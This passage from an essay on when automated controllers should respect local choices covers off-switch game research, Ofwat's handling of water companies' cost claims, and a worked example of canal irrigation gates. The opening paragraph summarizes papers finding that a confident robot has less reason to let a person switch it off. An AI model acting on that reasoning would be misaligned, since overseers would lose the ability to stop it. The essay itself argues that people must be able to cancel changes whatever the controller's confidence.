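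*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar result for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. The more certain the robot is, and the less rational it takes the person to be, the less reason it has to let her switch it off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person communicates a preference, and the robot learns from it before deciding. The paper proves that if people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. This holds even when people judge outcomes on several scales that they cannot combine into one. It concludes that learning models that ignore uncertainty are unsuitable for building such systems.

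A traffic controller that labels a pause "waste", with no probability attached, treats that label as certain. Even a stated probability may be wrong, so the controller's confidence should not determine whether people can stop it. The agency should be able to cancel a change without the controller being able to prevent it, and the people affected need to know about the change and be able to object without penalty. A town is also harder to model than the one person in the off-switch game, because its residents may disagree about whether to switch the controller off.

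### How Ofwat judged claims about local circumstances

This leaves open who has to prove that a difference is justified. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, has had to decide this in practice. Every five years it sets how much revenue each of 16 regional companies may collect. For its 2024 review, it modelled what an efficient company would spend on routine work, given factors such as its size and the complexity of its water treatment. It then expected companies to be as efficient as the one three-quarters of the way up the efficiency range. A company that spends more than the model predicts may be wasteful or may work in a difficult place.

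Companies could claim extra money for unusual local circumstances. According to Ofwat's *PR24 redeterminations*, the two main tests were whether the company had shown that the models did not adequately capture its circumstances, and that its estimate of the extra cost was efficient. The first test had four parts, listed in the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *PR24 PD vol 1*: whether the circumstances were unique, were outside management's control, involved a large enough sum to matter, and were already covered by the existing allowance. Ofwat published the claims early, in summer 2023, so that other companies could comment on them (Ofwat's *Data tables and models*).

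Ofwat put the burden of proof on the company and asked for "compelling evidence". It set a high standard because companies report circumstances that raise their costs and seldom mention those that lower them. The earlier arithmetic supports the standard. Suppose only 10 per cent of companies with high costs have a good local reason for them. If all of those companies make a claim, and so do half of the others, a claim raises the probability of a good reason only to 18 per cent, so a regulator needs more evidence than the claim itself.

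Ofwat received 64 claims worth £5.4 billion. It partly accepted 10 and dealt with another 29 by adjusting allowances for the whole industry, such as those for energy and replacing water mains. It moved another five to a different part of the review. A claim by one company can therefore reveal a gap in the model that affects every company.

Ofwat refused one claim based on a high standard of service. Anglian Water asked for more money because it leaks less than most companies and each further reduction costs more. Ofwat replied in *Expenditure allowances cost adjustment claims* that other companies had similarly low leakage and spent less per property. Anglian had also argued earlier that leakage depends largely on factors outside its control, such as soil and rainfall, which made it harder to attribute its low leakage to its own spending.

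Southern Water's claim took longer to resolve. Its *Cost Adjustment Claim* (2023) argues that treating sewage on the coast costs more and that the models left this out. The company said that 41 per cent of the people it serves live on the coast, against an industry average of 19 per cent, and that salt corrodes its equipment and summer visitors overload it. It asked for £126 million, but Ofwat refused, partly because the estimated effect of a coastal population changed when it removed Southern from the data. That is a fair reason to be wary of the estimate, but an effect limited to a few companies will often fail such a test, because leaving out one of them removes much of the evidence.

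Southern was one of five companies that took their price controls to the CMA. The CMA provisionally refused the coastal claim in October 2025, but allowed a claim for coastal sewage treatment in its *Final Determinations* (2026). By then the coastal claim had taken two years and eight months. The CMA also changed the cost models to include regional wages and energy costs, which some companies had claimed for separately. Of the seven claims that remained, it allowed three and rejected four for lack of evidence.

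An agency that runs canals or traffic signals could copy Ofwat's published claims, stated tests and appeal to another body. But it should replace the test of whether a cost was outside the company's control. That test helps to separate hardship from waste, but it would exclude any difference a town chose. The town should instead have to show that it made the choice knowingly and accepted the drawbacks.

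The standard of evidence should also be lower. In the example at the start of this section, the engineer does better to leave a setting alone whenever the chance that the community chose it exceeds 25 per cent. An engineer who required compelling evidence would remove many settings that people probably wanted, and a village has no consultants to prepare its case. Ofwat itself now relies somewhat less on comparing companies. Its *cost change draft determination 2026 asset health cross cutting issues appendix* (2026) gives more weight to company-specific evidence than to benchmarks in deciding what existing allowances should pay for.

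### A procedure, and a gate that shuts on Saturdays

These methods work better together than alone. An agency could take them in this order:

1. Flag differences that persist after allowing for the hour, the weekday and the season.
2. Look for a rule, a vote or some other recorded reason.
3. Ask the people affected, if an answer is likely to be worth its cost.
4. If doubt remains, try the change for a limited time, with notice and a way to stop it.
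5. Record a confirmed choice as a constraint, with its price and a review date, unless it endangers people or mainly burdens outsiders.

Suppose software manages the gates on a canal that serves a dozen villages. Farmers in one village shut their gate on Saturday nights, and the water runs past them. The software estimates that this costs the village $10,000 worth of crops a season. The farmers shut the gate on 38 of the last 40 Saturday nights in the irrigation season and on hardly any other night, so the pattern is not due to chance.

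The engineer finds nothing in the minutes of the farmers' water association. Of the 20 similar puzzles she has looked into, six turned out to be deliberate choices, so she starts with a 30 per cent probability that this closure was deliberate. She has no figure for what the village would lose if it was, so she uses a cautious guess of $300,000. According to the earlier table, she should ask.

The engineer visits and asks several farmers separately why they shut the gate, before she tells anyone what the water is worth. The association's chairman says the village lets the water go to a poorer village at the end of the canal, where the wells run low. If he is right, people in that village should know about the arrangement, and someone should remember roughly when it began. But the gate may be shut only because the gatekeeper likes to have Saturday evenings free, and the chairman may have come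 up with the explanation about the wells when the engineer arrived.

A trial can test the story about the wells. The gate stays open on Saturdays for four weeks of the 20-week season while the engineer measures the wells. Both villages get two weeks' notice and a telephone number that anyone can ring to have the gate shut. If costs are proportional to time, the trial gains $2,000 if nobody chose the closure and loses $6,000 if somebody did. On average, it costs $400 plus the cost of measuring, far less than the $54,000 that a 90 per cent reliable answer is worth.

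The trial could easily mislead her. In a wet month, the wells might stay full with or without the Saturday water. Some effects also take longer than four weeks to appear, as the pests did in Bali. In a severe drought, even a short trial could cause serious losses, because a village whose only well runs dry is in trouble on the first day. In that case, she should measure the wells without changing the gate.

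If the water level in the wells falls during the trial, the closure serves a purpose, intended or not, and should stay at least until the lower village has another source of water.

If the wells do not change and nobody downstream has heard of the arrangement, the chairman probably invented his reason. The engineer should still tell the association's members what she found and how much of their crops they lose to the closure, and ask them to vote on whether to keep it. They may keep it because they have come to like having one night a week when nobody needs to watch the water. The closure would then be a deliberate choice, even if it was not one before, because they would be giving up their own crops knowing the alternative.

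An invented reason does more harm when the person giving it benefits at other people's expense. The gatekeeper's free evenings cost his neighbours $10,000 a season. A secret ballot lets them object, though it may not help if his family owns most of the land and votes are weighted by acreage. If a whole village agrees on a false story to keep water that its neighbours need, the engineer must rely on evidence from those neighbours.

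Suppose the members vote to keep the closure. The controller's record might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Gate shut from 8 p.m. on Saturday to 8 a.m. on Sunday |
| Reason | Members want one night without irrigation work |
| Decision | Secret ballot of the association after a four-week trial, 31 votes to 9 |
| Price | About $10,000 worth of crops a season, which the members bear |
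| Review | After five seasons, or sooner if members ask or the price doubles |

The software then plans around the closure and keeps its price up to date. If a dry year doubles that price, the engineer contacts the association, and the gate stays shut on Saturdays until the members decide otherwise. The review date keeps the closure from being forgotten, as the school pause was. If nobody replies when the review falls due, the engineer should visit before changing anything, because the recorded vote puts the chance that the members still want the closure well above 25 per cent.

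An agency with hundreds of flagged differences could not visit every village. It would start where an answer is worth most, usually in the large villages. A difference that wastes $10,000 over ten years would not justify a visit and a trial that cost $20,000. Small communities would then keep their habits by default, including some inefficiencies they would have been glad to fix, such as silted ditches and forgotten timings.
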